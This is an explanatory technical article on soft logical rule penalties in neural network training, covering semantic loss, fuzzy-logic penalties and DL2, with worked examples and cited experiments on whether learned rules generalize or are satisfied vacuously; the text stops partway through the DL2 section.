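# Do soft logical penalties in training produce rules that generalize?

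## What a soft rule penalty is and what it would mean for the rule to generalize

A soft rule penalty is a term that developers add to a machine learning model's training loss to discourage outputs that break a stated logical rule. The rule might require that any photograph tagged "shark" also be tagged "fish". The penalty is zero when the model's outputs obey the rule and grows the further they depart from it. Because the penalty changes smoothly with the outputs, gradient descent can lower it alongside the ordinary loss. The method belongs to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic, and language model researchers now use similar methods. A model trained this way may learn to follow the rule wherever it applies, or it may learn only an easier way to keep the penalty small on its training inputs.

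### The combined objective

A neural network classifier turns an input into probabilities. For one photograph, an image tagger might give 0.9 to "shark" and, independently, 0.3 to "fish". In ordinary training a task loss measures how far these numbers lie from the labels that people supplied. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Gradient descent changes the network's parameters in small steps that lower this loss. A rule enters as a second term:

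total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

Here λ is the penalty weight, a number that the developer picks. At λ = 0 training ignores the rule.

Several papers use the same sum with different symbols. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, call the weight w, and Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, call it β. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, use the same form with a second term that scores a group of related answers together. They keep the ordinary loss in the sum to prevent trivial solutions. Without it, a tagger could satisfy the shark rule by giving every tag a probability of zero.

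One simple penalty is the probability that the model assigns to outputs the rule forbids. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) measures violation this way. The photograph above gets a penalty of 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, the probability of "shark" without "fish". If training raises the probability of "fish" to 0.95, the penalty drops to 0.045.

Wang and colleagues also showed how the penalty weight λ limits violations. Suppose the task loss lies between 0 and 1, and the lowest average violation of any available model is u. Then the model that minimizes the total loss has an average violation of at most u + 1/λ. (Its total loss cannot exceed that of the model with the lowest violation, which is at most 1 + λu. Divide by λ.) So a weight of 10 keeps the average violation within ten percentage points of u. The penalty may reduce accuracy, but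 not if the most accurate model is also among those with the lowest violation. Both results describe exact minimizers, which gradient descent on a deep network may not find, and both concern averages over the distribution from which the training inputs are drawn.

### The rule P → Q

The shark rule has the form P → Q, "if P then Q", where the antecedent P is "the photograph shows a shark" and the consequent Q is "the photograph shows a fish". *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a survey of the field, uses the same example. The rule is broken in only one of the four possible cases, when P is true and Q is false.

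| P: "shark" | Q: "fish" | P → Q | A photograph with these tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | holds | a shark, tagged correctly |
| true | false | broken | a shark that the tagger leaves out of the fish |
| false | true | holds | a trout |
| false | false | holds | a bicycle |

The penalty depends only on the probability of the second row, so it doesn't matter how the remaining probability is divided among the other three. If training on the same photograph leaves "fish" at 0.3 but lowers "shark" from 0.9 to 0.05, the penalty becomes 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. This is slightly lower than the 0.045 that came from learning that the shark is a fish. Satisfying a rule by making P false is called vacuous satisfaction, and it causes most of the difficulty in deciding what a penalty has taught.

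### Why developers use penalties anyway

The penalty needs no labels, because computing 0.9 × 0.7 takes only the model's outputs. A developer with a few hundred labeled photographs and a million unlabeled ones can therefore apply the penalty to all of them.

Rules can also carry knowledge that the labels lack. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If a first sentence entails a second, and the second contradicts a third, then the first must contradict the third. This rule relates three pairs of sentences, but each training label covers only one. A model built on the language model BERT scored about 90% on a standard test of single pairs, yet it broke the rule in about 46% of the unlabeled triples where its own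 answers met both conditions. Li and colleagues also point out that an ordinary label is itself a rule whose condition is always true, and that under one common translation of logic into arithmetic, its penalty is exactly cross-entropy. The label loss and the rule penalty in the combined objective can therefore be seen as the same kind of term.

A soft penalty is also convenient because it leaves the network's architecture and optimizer unchanged and adds no computation after training. Constrained inference, which rules out forbidden outputs when the model is in use, requires extra computation for every input.

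The survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues lists another reason for putting rules into networks, which is to guarantee compliance, but a penalty does not provide that guarantee. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested semantic loss, a widely used penalty, with formulas written by language models. Consistency with the rules rarely reached 1, the score for full compliance, and on Sudoku it was between 0.23 and 0.42. Softness is sometimes an advantage, though, because many useful rules have exceptions.

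Soft rule penalties grew out of work on language processing with few labels. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, trained a model to pick out the author, title and other fields of a bibliographic citation. Their method labeled unannotated citations by maximizing the model's score minus a penalty for each broken rule, such as "the citation can only start with author or editor", and then retrained the model on the result. They penalized violations instead of forbidding them because a few of the rules clashed with correct labels. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, put the penalty into the training objective. They subtracted from the model's log-likelihood the distance between its predictions and the nearest distribution that meets the constraints on average, for instance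 at least one expected verb per sentence. Probabilistic soft logic, which Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015) set out in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, added truth values between 0 and 1. It gives each if-then rule a weight and a penalty that grows with how far the rule is from being satisfied. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, applied posterior regularization and soft logic to deep networks. At each step they adjusted the network's predictions toward the rules to make a "teacher", and trained the network to imitate it. At test time the teacher, with the rules still applied, generally did better than the network alone, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the rules.

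### Four tests of generalization

"The model learned the rule" can mean at least four things, here in rough order of ambition:

1. The rule holds on held-out data like the training data, such as new photographs from the same source.
2. The rule holds on shifted data, meaning inputs from a different distribution: drawings of sharks, say, or photographs through murky water.
3. The rule holds for the intended reason. Where P really is true, the model's outputs make Q true.
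4. The consequences of the rule carry over to new entities and new combinations of rules. A model that learns that the wobbegong is a shark should treat it as a fish, and if another rule gives fish gills, it should give the wobbegong gills as well.

The order is not strict. A model could pass the third test on familiar photographs and fail the second.

Theory helps most with held-out data. Wang and colleagues bound the gap between how much a model violates a rule on an unlabeled sample and how much it violates the rule on the distribution the sample came from. For model classes of limited complexity, the gap shrinks as the sample grows. Like the usual guarantees in machine learning, this one does not cover inputs from a different distribution. Even on held-out data, Ganchev and colleagues warned in 2010, parameters that satisfy the constraints in training might not satisfy them on a test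 corpus, and they suggested applying the constraints again at prediction time.

A near-perfect score on familiar data can be a poor guide to performance on shifted data. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness in neural constraint solvers, compared solvers on familiar puzzles and on puzzles with a different spread of difficulty. All the solvers were close to perfect on the familiar puzzles. On the shifted Sudoku puzzles, the violation rate of one neural solver, AKOrN, levelled off at about 10.5%, even with 4,096 samples and a vote among them. The comparison concerns neural solvers in general, not soft penalties in particular, so it is little more than a reason to test separately on shifted data.

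The standard illustration of the third test comes from *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They removed the labels from every handwritten 6 in a training set and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6. The network is meant to learn 9s from their labels and use the rule to learn 6s. But it can also satisfy the rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, in which case it learns nothing about 6s.

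Pres and colleagues illustrate the fourth test with a language model that learns a new fact. If training teaches the model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should also come to reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. A model that has only memorized the first sentence will not. Most people probably mean this when they say that a person has learned a rule, and passing the test requires far more than a low penalty on the training inputs.

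### Why the satisfaction rate is not enough

The satisfaction rate, the share of test inputs on which the model's outputs obey the rule, is the obvious measure, but for a rule P → Q it counts every input where P is false as a success. For sentiment classification, Hu and colleagues used the rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (2018) notes that this rule is vacuously true of any sentence without that structure. If one sentence in twenty has the structure, a model that breaks the rule on all of those sentences still has a satisfaction rate of 95%.

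The remedy is to count only the inputs where the antecedent is true:

conditional satisfaction rate = (inputs with P true and Q true) / (inputs with P true)

The satisfaction rate and the conditional rate can differ greatly. Li and colleagues (2019) measured both, as violation rates, for the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second contradicts the first. A BERT model trained without any rule penalty broke the rule on 18.1% of all sentence pairs, and on 59.6% of the pairs where it predicted a contradiction in at least one direction. So its satisfaction rate was about 82% and its conditional rate about 40%. The satisfaction rate was higher because the rule came into play on only about 30% of pairs (18.1 divided by 59.6). If the model had predicted contradictions half as often and been just as inconsistent when it did, its satisfaction rate would have risen to about 91%.

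This version of the conditional rate counts only cases where the model predicts P, so it misses cases where P is true but the model doesn't predict it. Suppose three invented taggers label the same 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show sharks. Tagger C never uses the tag "shark" and doesn't tag the sharks as "fish" either.

| | Photographs tagged "shark" | Of these, also tagged "fish" | Satisfaction rate | Conditional rate, P from the model | Conditional rate, P from the labels |
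| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagger A | the 100 sharks | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tagger B | the 100 sharks | 60 | 96% | 60% | 60% |
| Tagger C | none | none | 100% | undefined | 0% |

C ties with A and beats B on satisfaction rate. When P is taken from the model, C has no score, and a tagger that used "shark" on only two or three easy photographs could get a perfect score. Only the last column ranks C correctly, and it requires labels for P on the test set. Without those labels, the next best option is to report the conditional rate together with how often the model makes P true. Ordinary accuracy is needed as well, because a tagger that put "fish" on every photograph, whatever it showed, could score 100% in all three rate columns.

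Even the label-based rate does not cover the fourth test. Takemura and Inoue's *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a task in which a network sees two handwritten digits and the only label is their sum. Training covers four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how the network must read 0 and 1, but the other two allow several readings of 2, 3 and 4. With only the digits 0 to 4 available, the network can read them correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every training sum right. Training does not include a 3 paired with a 4, for which the intended reading gives 7 and the other two give 5 and 3. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) makes the general point that rules can allow several such readings even when the model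 satisfies every rule.

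## Semantic loss: penalizing the probability of breaking the rule

The penalty in the shark example was the probability of breaking the rule. Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

semantic loss = −log(probability that the outputs obey the rule)

To find that probability, treat each output of the network as the probability that its label is true, independent of the other labels. The tagger that gave 0.9 to "shark" and 0.3 to "fish" had a 0.63 chance of breaking the rule, so it obeys the rule with probability 0.37, and its semantic loss is −log 0.37 = 0.99 (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below). The two penalties are nearly equal for small violations. For example, a violation probability of 0.045 gives a semantic loss of 0.046. They diverge when the outputs almost certainly break the rule, because semantic loss grows without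 limit as the probability of obeying approaches zero.

An assignment marks each output in the rule as true or false. If the model predicts that an output is true with probability p, that output contributes a factor of p when the assignment marks it true and 1 − p when the assignment marks it false. The probability of the assignment is the product of these factors. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all assignments that satisfy the rule.

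### Exactly one of three

Suppose a network has three outputs, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, and the rule is that exactly one of them is true. Three assignments satisfy the rule.

| Assignment | Product | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| only the first is true | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.336 |
| only the second is true | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.036 |
| only the third is true | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.096 |
| total | | 0.468 |

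The semantic loss is −log 0.468 = 0.76. If the outputs were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it would be 0.20 whichever output had the 0.9, because the rule doesn't specify which output should be true.

Gradient descent nevertheless favors one output. At 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the three outputs are about −0.09, 0.77 and 0.81, so a small step lowers the second and third outputs and slightly raises the first. It favors the first because that output was already the largest. If the third was the right answer, the step made the prediction worse, so the method depends on the labeled examples having already made the right output the largest.

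### Why this formula and not another

Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of axioms, and proved that no other function satisfies them all, apart from multiples of the same function. (The penalty weight absorbs the multiple.) These axioms do most of the work:

- If one rule is stricter than another, its loss is at least as large.
- For a rule about a single output, such as "the first output is true", the loss is cross-entropy, exactly as for a label.
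- If two rules have no outputs in common, the loss for both together is the sum of their separate losses.
- If two rules can never hold at once, then for some constant K, the quantity K^(−loss) for "one or the other" is the sum of the two separate quantities.

The remaining axioms are mostly routine. For example, a rule that is always true has zero loss, and renaming the outputs does not change the loss. The proof relies on K^(−loss) behaving like a probability. It equals 1 for a rule that is always true, and it adds up over mutually exclusive cases. The second and third axioms fix its value for each complete assignment. Since every rule is a list of complete assignments, this determines its value for every rule. The plain violation probability of the previous section fails the second axiom because its loss for a missed label is 1 − p, while cross-entropy is −log p.

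The second axiom also links semantic loss to language models. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) observes that a language model's ordinary training loss is the semantic loss of one long "and" over next-token predictions.

The first axiom has the most useful consequence. Logically equivalent formulas must have equal losses, because each is at least as strict as the other. "If shark then fish", "not a shark, or a fish" and "if not a fish then not a shark" all get the same penalty, whatever the network's outputs. Fuzzy logics, the main alternative, generally lack this property, so a developer who uses them has to consider how each rule is phrased. But the same property prevents semantic loss from representing the direction of a rule, so, like the simpler penalty, it allows vacuous satisfaction.

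The uniqueness theorem shows that only one loss fits the axioms, but it doesn't address what a network learns by minimizing that loss. The third axiom is also a substantive choice, because it introduces the assumption that the network's outputs are independent coin flips.

### Computing it with circuits

Listing the assignments is easy with three outputs, but 20 outputs have about a million assignments, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call the sum in semantic loss a weighted model count, where a "model" is an assignment that satisfies the formula and its weight is its probability. No known method computes this count quickly for every formula.

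Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition in the formula usually gives the wrong answer. For "shark or fish" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, addition counts photographs with both tags twice and gives 1.2, which isn't a probability. Rewriting the formula as "shark, or else not shark but fish" fixes this, which gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. Multiplication also goes wrong when its parts share an output. For example, it gives 0.81 for "shark and shark", which should be 0.9.

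Knowledge compilation generalizes this rewriting. A compiler turns the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that is both deterministic and decomposable. Deterministic means that no two inputs of an "or" gate can be true together, and decomposable means that the inputs of each "and" gate depend on separate variables (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026, *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*). In such a circuit the replacement is exact. Passing the neural network's outputs up through the circuit gives the probability of obeying the rule, and a pass back down gives the gradient. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

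Reusing intermediate results reduces the computation. A program can go through the three outputs above one at a time and track two numbers: the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has.

| After output | None true | Exactly one true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first (0.7) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| second (0.2) | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| third (0.4) | 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.468 |

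The answer matches the earlier one, and each additional output adds only one row. The direct formula for n outputs has n products of n factors each, so the work grows with the square of n.

A developer compiles each rule once, before training, and reuses the circuit for every input. Compilation is efficient when each part of the formula interacts with only a few others, but for some rules exact compilation is hard in theory, and the circuit can grow too large to use. Xu and colleagues relied on a specialized compiler for their rule about paths in a grid of only 16 points. In October 2026, *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* still had to drop some constraint problems from one of its test sets because their circuits were too big.

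### The 2018 experiments

Xu and colleagues published two groups of experiments in 2018. In one, labels were scarce and the rule was simple. In the other, every example had a label but valid outputs were rare.

The simple rule was that an image belongs to exactly one of ten classes. The experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used the labels of only 100 training images and applied semantic loss to the unlabeled images too. Adding semantic loss raised test accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%, averaged over ten runs. With 1,000 labels, accuracy rose from 94.26% to 98.78%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it rose from 69.45% to 86.74% with 100 labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it rose from 77.13% to 81.79% with 4,000 labels, based on a single run.

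The rule holds for every image and contains no information about what a 7 looks like. The large gain comes from the loss pushing the leading output up and the others down, as in the worked example. On unlabeled images this forces the network to make confident predictions, and doing so across thousands of images tends to move its decision boundaries into the gaps between clusters of similar images. One of the baselines supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues replaced semantic loss with an entropy penalty, which rewards confident predictions without using logic, and reached 96.27% with 100 labels. So about nine tenths of the improvement was available without the rule.

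When all the training images had labels, semantic loss made almost no difference to accuracy. MNIST accuracy was 99.36% with it and 99.34% without it, and accuracy on the other two datasets changed by less than a tenth of a point. The network could already fit the labels almost perfectly, and because the labels satisfy the rule, fitting them left the penalty close to zero.

With harder rules, the penalty could help even when all the training examples were labeled. In the first task, a network received a 4-by-4 grid with about a third of its edges removed, along with a start and an end point, and had to mark the edges of the shortest path. The rule required the marked edges to form a valid path between the two points. There were 1,600 examples, 60% of them for training. The second task used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The network saw how a person ranked six kinds and had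 to predict the order of the other four, using 16 outputs of the form "item i is in position j". Only 24 of the 65,536 possible assignments are valid orderings.

| | Obeys the rule | Entirely correct | Single outputs correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid paths, no penalty | 6.99% | 5.62% | 85.91% |
| Grid paths, semantic loss | 69.89% | 28.51% | 83.14% |
| Sushi rankings, no penalty | 2.72% | 1.01% | 75.78% |
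| Sushi rankings, semantic loss | 55.28% | 13.59% | 72.43% |

The last column shows why ordinary training does so badly here. A valid sushi ordering has four true outputs and 12 false ones, so a network that marked everything false would get 75% of single outputs right but never produce a valid ordering. The network trained without the penalty scored barely above 75%. With semantic loss, the network scored a few points lower on this misleading measure but produced valid orderings about 20 times as often.

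The first two columns show that, without the penalty, the grid network rarely drew a valid path, but about 80% of the valid paths it drew were correct (5.62 out of 6.99). With the penalty, only about 41% were correct. The network drew valid paths much more often and found more of the correct ones, but most of the additional valid paths were wrong. This is consistent with how the penalty works, since any valid path brings it to zero, whether or not the path is correct.

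These are large gains on new examples from the same source as the training data, which is the least demanding of the four tests of generalization. Even there, 30% of the paths and 45% of the orderings were invalid. Semantic loss cannot correct such errors at test time because, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes, predictions then come directly from the network with no logical step in between. Xu and colleagues did not test shifted data, such as larger or differently shaped grids, so their results don't show whether the network learned what a path is or only what paths look like in 4-by-4 grids with a third of the edges missing.

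### Eighteen tasks in 2026

The more recent *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tests semantic loss more broadly, on 18 tasks, with a penalty weight of 1 and five runs for each task. With the correct formula, the share of test predictions that obeyed the rule rose on nearly every task where it could improve, but the size of the gain varied widely. The share rose from 0.06 to 0.88 on a sushi ranking task, from 0.65 to 0.81 on a set of road-scene requirements, from 0.11 to 0.23 on Sudoku, and only from 0.19 to 0.21 on a visual reasoning task called kand-logic.

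Obeying the rule more often barely improved the predictions. The average change in F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was at most 0.02. The gap was largest on Sushi, where compliance rose by 0.82 but F1 rose by only 0.02, to 0.18. The network had learned to produce orderings but not people's preferences, much as the 2018 grid network had learned to draw paths. Sudoku was an exception, with F1 rising from 0.74 to 0.85. A plausible reason is that a Sudoku rule excludes so many wrong answers that an answer that obeys it is nearly always right.

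Some of the formulas that language models wrote for the paper were wrong. Those that were too loose did little harm. One for CIFAR-10 images allowed 19 times as many assignments as it should have, and compliance with the true rule still rose slightly. Formulas that were too strict were worse than no penalty. One allowed only 2% of the valid assignments, and compliance with the true rule fell from 0.66 to 0.42. When a formula is too strict, the penalty pushes the network away from answers that the labels train it to give, and the resulting compromise can violate both. If the exact rule is uncertain, a formula that permits too much is therefore safer than one that permits too little.

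### The independence assumption

Semantic loss assumes that the outputs are independent given the input. This assumption makes the circuits fast to evaluate but limits what the network can express, and researchers have argued since 2024 about how much that limit matters.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) argues against using semantic loss with independent outputs. Its example is a traffic light whose red and green lights are never on together. Suppose a camera image is too blurred to show which light is on. A sensible belief would be 50% "only red" and 50% "only green", which obeys the rule with certainty, but two independent outputs can't represent it. If both outputs are 0.5, the probability that both lights are on is 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.29. The loss reaches zero only if one output is exactly 0, so training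 pushes the network towards ruling out one of the lights without any evidence.

Van Krieken and colleagues proved that this happens in general. With independent outputs, semantic loss is zero only if the outputs the network is completely certain about already guarantee the rule, whatever the rest turn out to be. For the traffic light, certainty about one output is enough, but for "exactly one of ten classes", the network must be certain about all ten. If a scrawled digit could equally well be a 4 or a 9, outputs of 0.5 for each and 0 for the rest give a loss of 0.69, while complete confidence in the wrong digit gives a loss of 0. The same pressure that produced the MNIST gains therefore also produces overconfidence. It did little damage there, presumably because most handwritten digits have one clear reading.

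They also showed that the loss is awkward to minimize. Its zero points are often isolated, as they are for the ten classes. A network that has settled on 4 can't move gradually to 9 without passing through a region of higher loss, so early mistakes tend to persist. The traffic light is easier because its zero points are all connected through "both off". The loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and has no such barriers when the network assigns a probability to each complete combination of output values. With independent outputs, it is convex only when the rule just fixes the values of certain outputs, which makes it equivalent to a set of labels.

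In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) disputed the diagnosis. They built the traffic light out of MNIST images, with a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off", and trained two independent networks only on whether each pair obeyed the rule. The networks learned to classify both digits almost perfectly when the training data included pairs that broke the rule, but predicted "both off" for every pair when it included only pairs that obeyed it. They concluded that leaving out the negative examples caused the failure. They added that the critique does not apply when semantic loss is only an extra term beside a label loss, which is how soft rule penalties normally work.

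In reply, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, pointed out that the negative examples had revealed the digits, because both digits must be 1 if a pair breaks the rule. They changed the task so that the label was whether two digits, each a 0 or a 1, were different. These labels fit the correct reading and one that swaps all the 0s and 1s (a "reasoning shortcut") equally well. All 20 training runs predicted the labels correctly, but 11 of them had swapped the digits, with high confidence. For a pair with one 0 and one 1, the labels justify only even odds on the two readings. To express that, a model that predicts each digit independently would have to give each a 0.5 probability of being 1, which spreads the probability over all four combinations and gets the label right only half the time.

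Both sides seem to be right about different cases. Where labels or negative examples determine the answer, assuming independent outputs does little harm and speeds up training. Where the rule leaves several answers open, a network with independent outputs has to pick one and can't represent the uncertainty among them. Adding a label loss helps only partly, because semantic loss is the only term that applies to unlabeled inputs, where a rule penalty is supposed to be most useful. Labels affect the predictions on those inputs only indirectly, through shared parameters.

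### Spreading probability over the allowed outputs

One response is to change the target. Semantic loss is satisfied when any allowed assignment takes all the probability. Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle, in *Semantic Objective Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, proposed penalizing the distance between the network's predictions and the uniform distribution over all the allowed assignments. For the rule "exactly one of two", the target is 50% for each of the two valid assignments and nothing for the others. One of their distance measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If m assignments are allowed, it gives

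penalty = −log m − (average of log q over the allowed assignments)

where q is the probability that the network gives to an assignment. Semantic loss takes the logarithm of a sum, so one large term is enough. The new penalty averages logarithms, so it becomes large if any allowed assignment has a probability near zero. It has a single minimum, at the uniform distribution.

Mendez-Lucero and colleagues compared the penalties on fully labeled MNIST with the exactly-one rule. The best accuracies were close: 98.44% and 98.35% for two versions of the new penalty, 97.78% for semantic loss, and 97.60% with no penalty. The penalties differed more in their sensitivity to the penalty weight. With a large enough weight, semantic loss drove accuracy below 10%, while accuracy with the new penalties never fell below 94%. A network would score roughly 10% by putting every image in the same class, which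 satisfies the exactly-one rule perfectly. A penalty whose only minimum favors no class does not reward this.

The uniform target has its own weakness because it treats all classes as equally likely for a given image, which "exactly one class" does not imply. A network that is confident and correct therefore receives a heavy penalty, and the method relies on the label loss to outweigh it. The experiments measured accuracy, not how often the networks obeyed the rule, so they don't show whether networks learn rules better with the new penalty.

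Changing the target also doesn't remove the limits of independent outputs. In their 2025 paper, van Krieken and colleagues tried a uniform target on the task with two digits. A network with independent outputs learned almost nothing, and its label accuracy was 51%. A network whose prediction of the second digit depended on the first reached 99.9% label accuracy. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy on the digits was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 55 when the same network used semantic loss. The network needed both the uniform target and the dependent outputs to give correct labels while remaining suitably unsure about the digits.

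Training a network with rules takes more computation when its outputs depend on each other. One compromise is to mix several networks whose outputs are independent, but van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2024 that the number of networks needed to cover an arbitrary set of allowed assignments can grow exponentially with the number of outputs. Researchers have had to approximate the semantic loss for models that generate their outputs one at a time, such as text generators.

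## Differentiable logics: replacing and, or and implies with smooth functions

For some rules, the circuit that computes semantic loss is too large to use. A differentiable logic avoids this problem by replacing each connective with an arithmetic function. A program can then evaluate a formula from the inside out, in time proportional to the formula's length. The drawback is that logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can produce different penalties.

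Most of these logics come from fuzzy logic, where a vague statement such as "she is tall" can have any truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). In training, the network's output for "shark" serves as the truth value of "this photograph shows a shark". The penalty is either 1 minus the rule's truth value or the negative logarithm of that value.

### Three fuzzy logics

Let p and q be the truth values of P and Q. The three most common fuzzy logics, as developers use them in training, all give "not P" the value 1 − p but differ in the other connectives.

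| | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | min(p, q) | max(p + q − 1, 0) | pq |
| P or Q | max(p, q) | min(p + q, 1) | p + q − pq |
| P → Q, material | max(1 − p, q) | min(1 − p + q, 1) | 1 − p + pq |
| P → Q, residual | 1 if p ≤ q, otherwise q | min(1 − p + q, 1) | 1 if p ≤ q, otherwise q/p |

When p and q are 0 or 1, every entry agrees with ordinary logic. Implication has two rows because logicians define it in two ways. Material implication is "not P, or Q". Residual implication is the largest value x for which "P and x" is no truer than Q. In product logic with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, that is the largest x with 0.9x ≤ 0.3, which is about 0.33.

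The next table applies the shark rule to two photographs. The slopes show how fast the rule's truth value changes as the output for "shark" or "fish" rises. Training raises outputs with positive slopes and lowers outputs with negative ones.

| | Truth at shark 0.9, fish 0.3 | Slopes (shark, fish) | Truth at shark 0.4, fish 0.5 | Slopes (shark, fish) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel, material | 0.30 | 0, 1 | 0.60 | −1, 0 |
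| Gödel, residual | 0.30 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.40 | −1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Product, material | 0.37 | −0.70, 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.50, 0.40 |
| Product, residual | 0.33 | −0.37, 1.11 | 1 | 0, 0 |

For the photograph with outputs of 0.9 and 0.3, the logics give similar truth values but different slopes. Training with either Gödel version only raises "fish", while training with Łukasiewicz logic lowers "shark" as fast as it raises "fish". Product logic with material implication gives 0.37, the same as the probability of obeying the rule in the previous section, so here its negative logarithm is exactly the semantic loss. Because the two methods are similar beyond this example, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, expected semantic loss to share many of product logic's practical problems.

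The slope in Gödel logic can also change direction abruptly. With "fish" at 0.3, the whole slope of material implication shifts from "fish" to "shark" when "shark" falls from 0.71 to 0.69. Van Krieken and colleagues found that this can trap gradient descent. For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", starting from A = 0.4, B = 0.2 and C = 0.1, training raises A to 0.5, where the slope reverses and pushes it back. Only 88.8% of random starting points led to a solution.

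For the photograph with outputs of 0.4 and 0.5, the rule is completely true and the slope is zero in three of the five versions. This happens with residual implications whenever p ≤ q, which covers half of all possible pairs. Van Krieken and colleagues saw this as a possible weakness, since a network that is unsure about both tags probably has more to learn. But a zero slope can also be reasonable, because a 40% belief in "shark" and a 50% belief in "fish" are compatible with every shark being a fish. Product logic's 20% chance of a violation assumes that the two outputs are independent. A Łukasiewicz penalty therefore has no effect on an uncertain network in such cases, while semantic loss would push it toward a more definite answer.

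### Rules about every input

A rule normally covers every photograph, so the penalty also has to join many truth values with "and". Weaknesses that hardly matter for two statements become serious for ten:

- With the Gödel minimum, only the photograph that violates the rule most has any slope, and it may be a genuine exception, such as a raven covered in red paint.
- The Łukasiewicz version has no slope unless the average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of photographs. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that this holds for only 1 in n! of the possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten photographs.
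- In product logic, the slope for each photograph is the product of all the other truth values. If ten photographs are all at 0.5, it is only 0.002.

Product logic is easy to fix by taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The slope for each photograph is then 1 divided by its own truth value, so the worst violations get the strongest correction. Van Krieken and colleagues tested this on MNIST with labels for 1% of the training images, using rules such as "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". Without any rules, the network's accuracy was 95.2%. When they varied only the function that joins the inputs, accuracy rose to 96.3% with the logarithm of the product, but was well below the no-rules result with the minimum (86.6%) and the Łukasiewicz version (78.2%).

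Logic tensor networks, which Serafini and Garcez introduced in 2016, apply fuzzy operators to rules about objects and their relations. For example, a neural network takes the vectors that represent two objects and returns the truth value of "x is part of y". Van Krieken and colleagues work through the rule that the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests. In their example, a network assigns 0.9 to one object being a chair and 0.95 to a second object being part of it, but only 0.5 to the second object being a cushion and 0.1 to it being an armrest. Under product logic the rule has a truth value of 0.61. That value changes fastest with the "cushion" score, with a slope of 0.77 compared with 0.43 for "armrest", so training pushes the network most strongly toward "cushion", the conclusion a person would probably draw.

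Logic tensor networks can also apply their rules after training. In *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2026) describe how a program computes the truth value of every possible output and returns the output with the highest value. They add that a 2023 version of logic tensor networks, which works with logarithms throughout, is more effective than earlier versions.

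### DL2: distances instead of truth values

Many useful rules compare numbers, such as "this output is at most 0.1". *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) builds a logic around such comparisons. It turns each formula directly into a loss that is 0 when the formula is satisfied and has no upper limit.

| Formula | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| s ≤ t | max(s − t, 0) |
| s = t | the distance between s and t |
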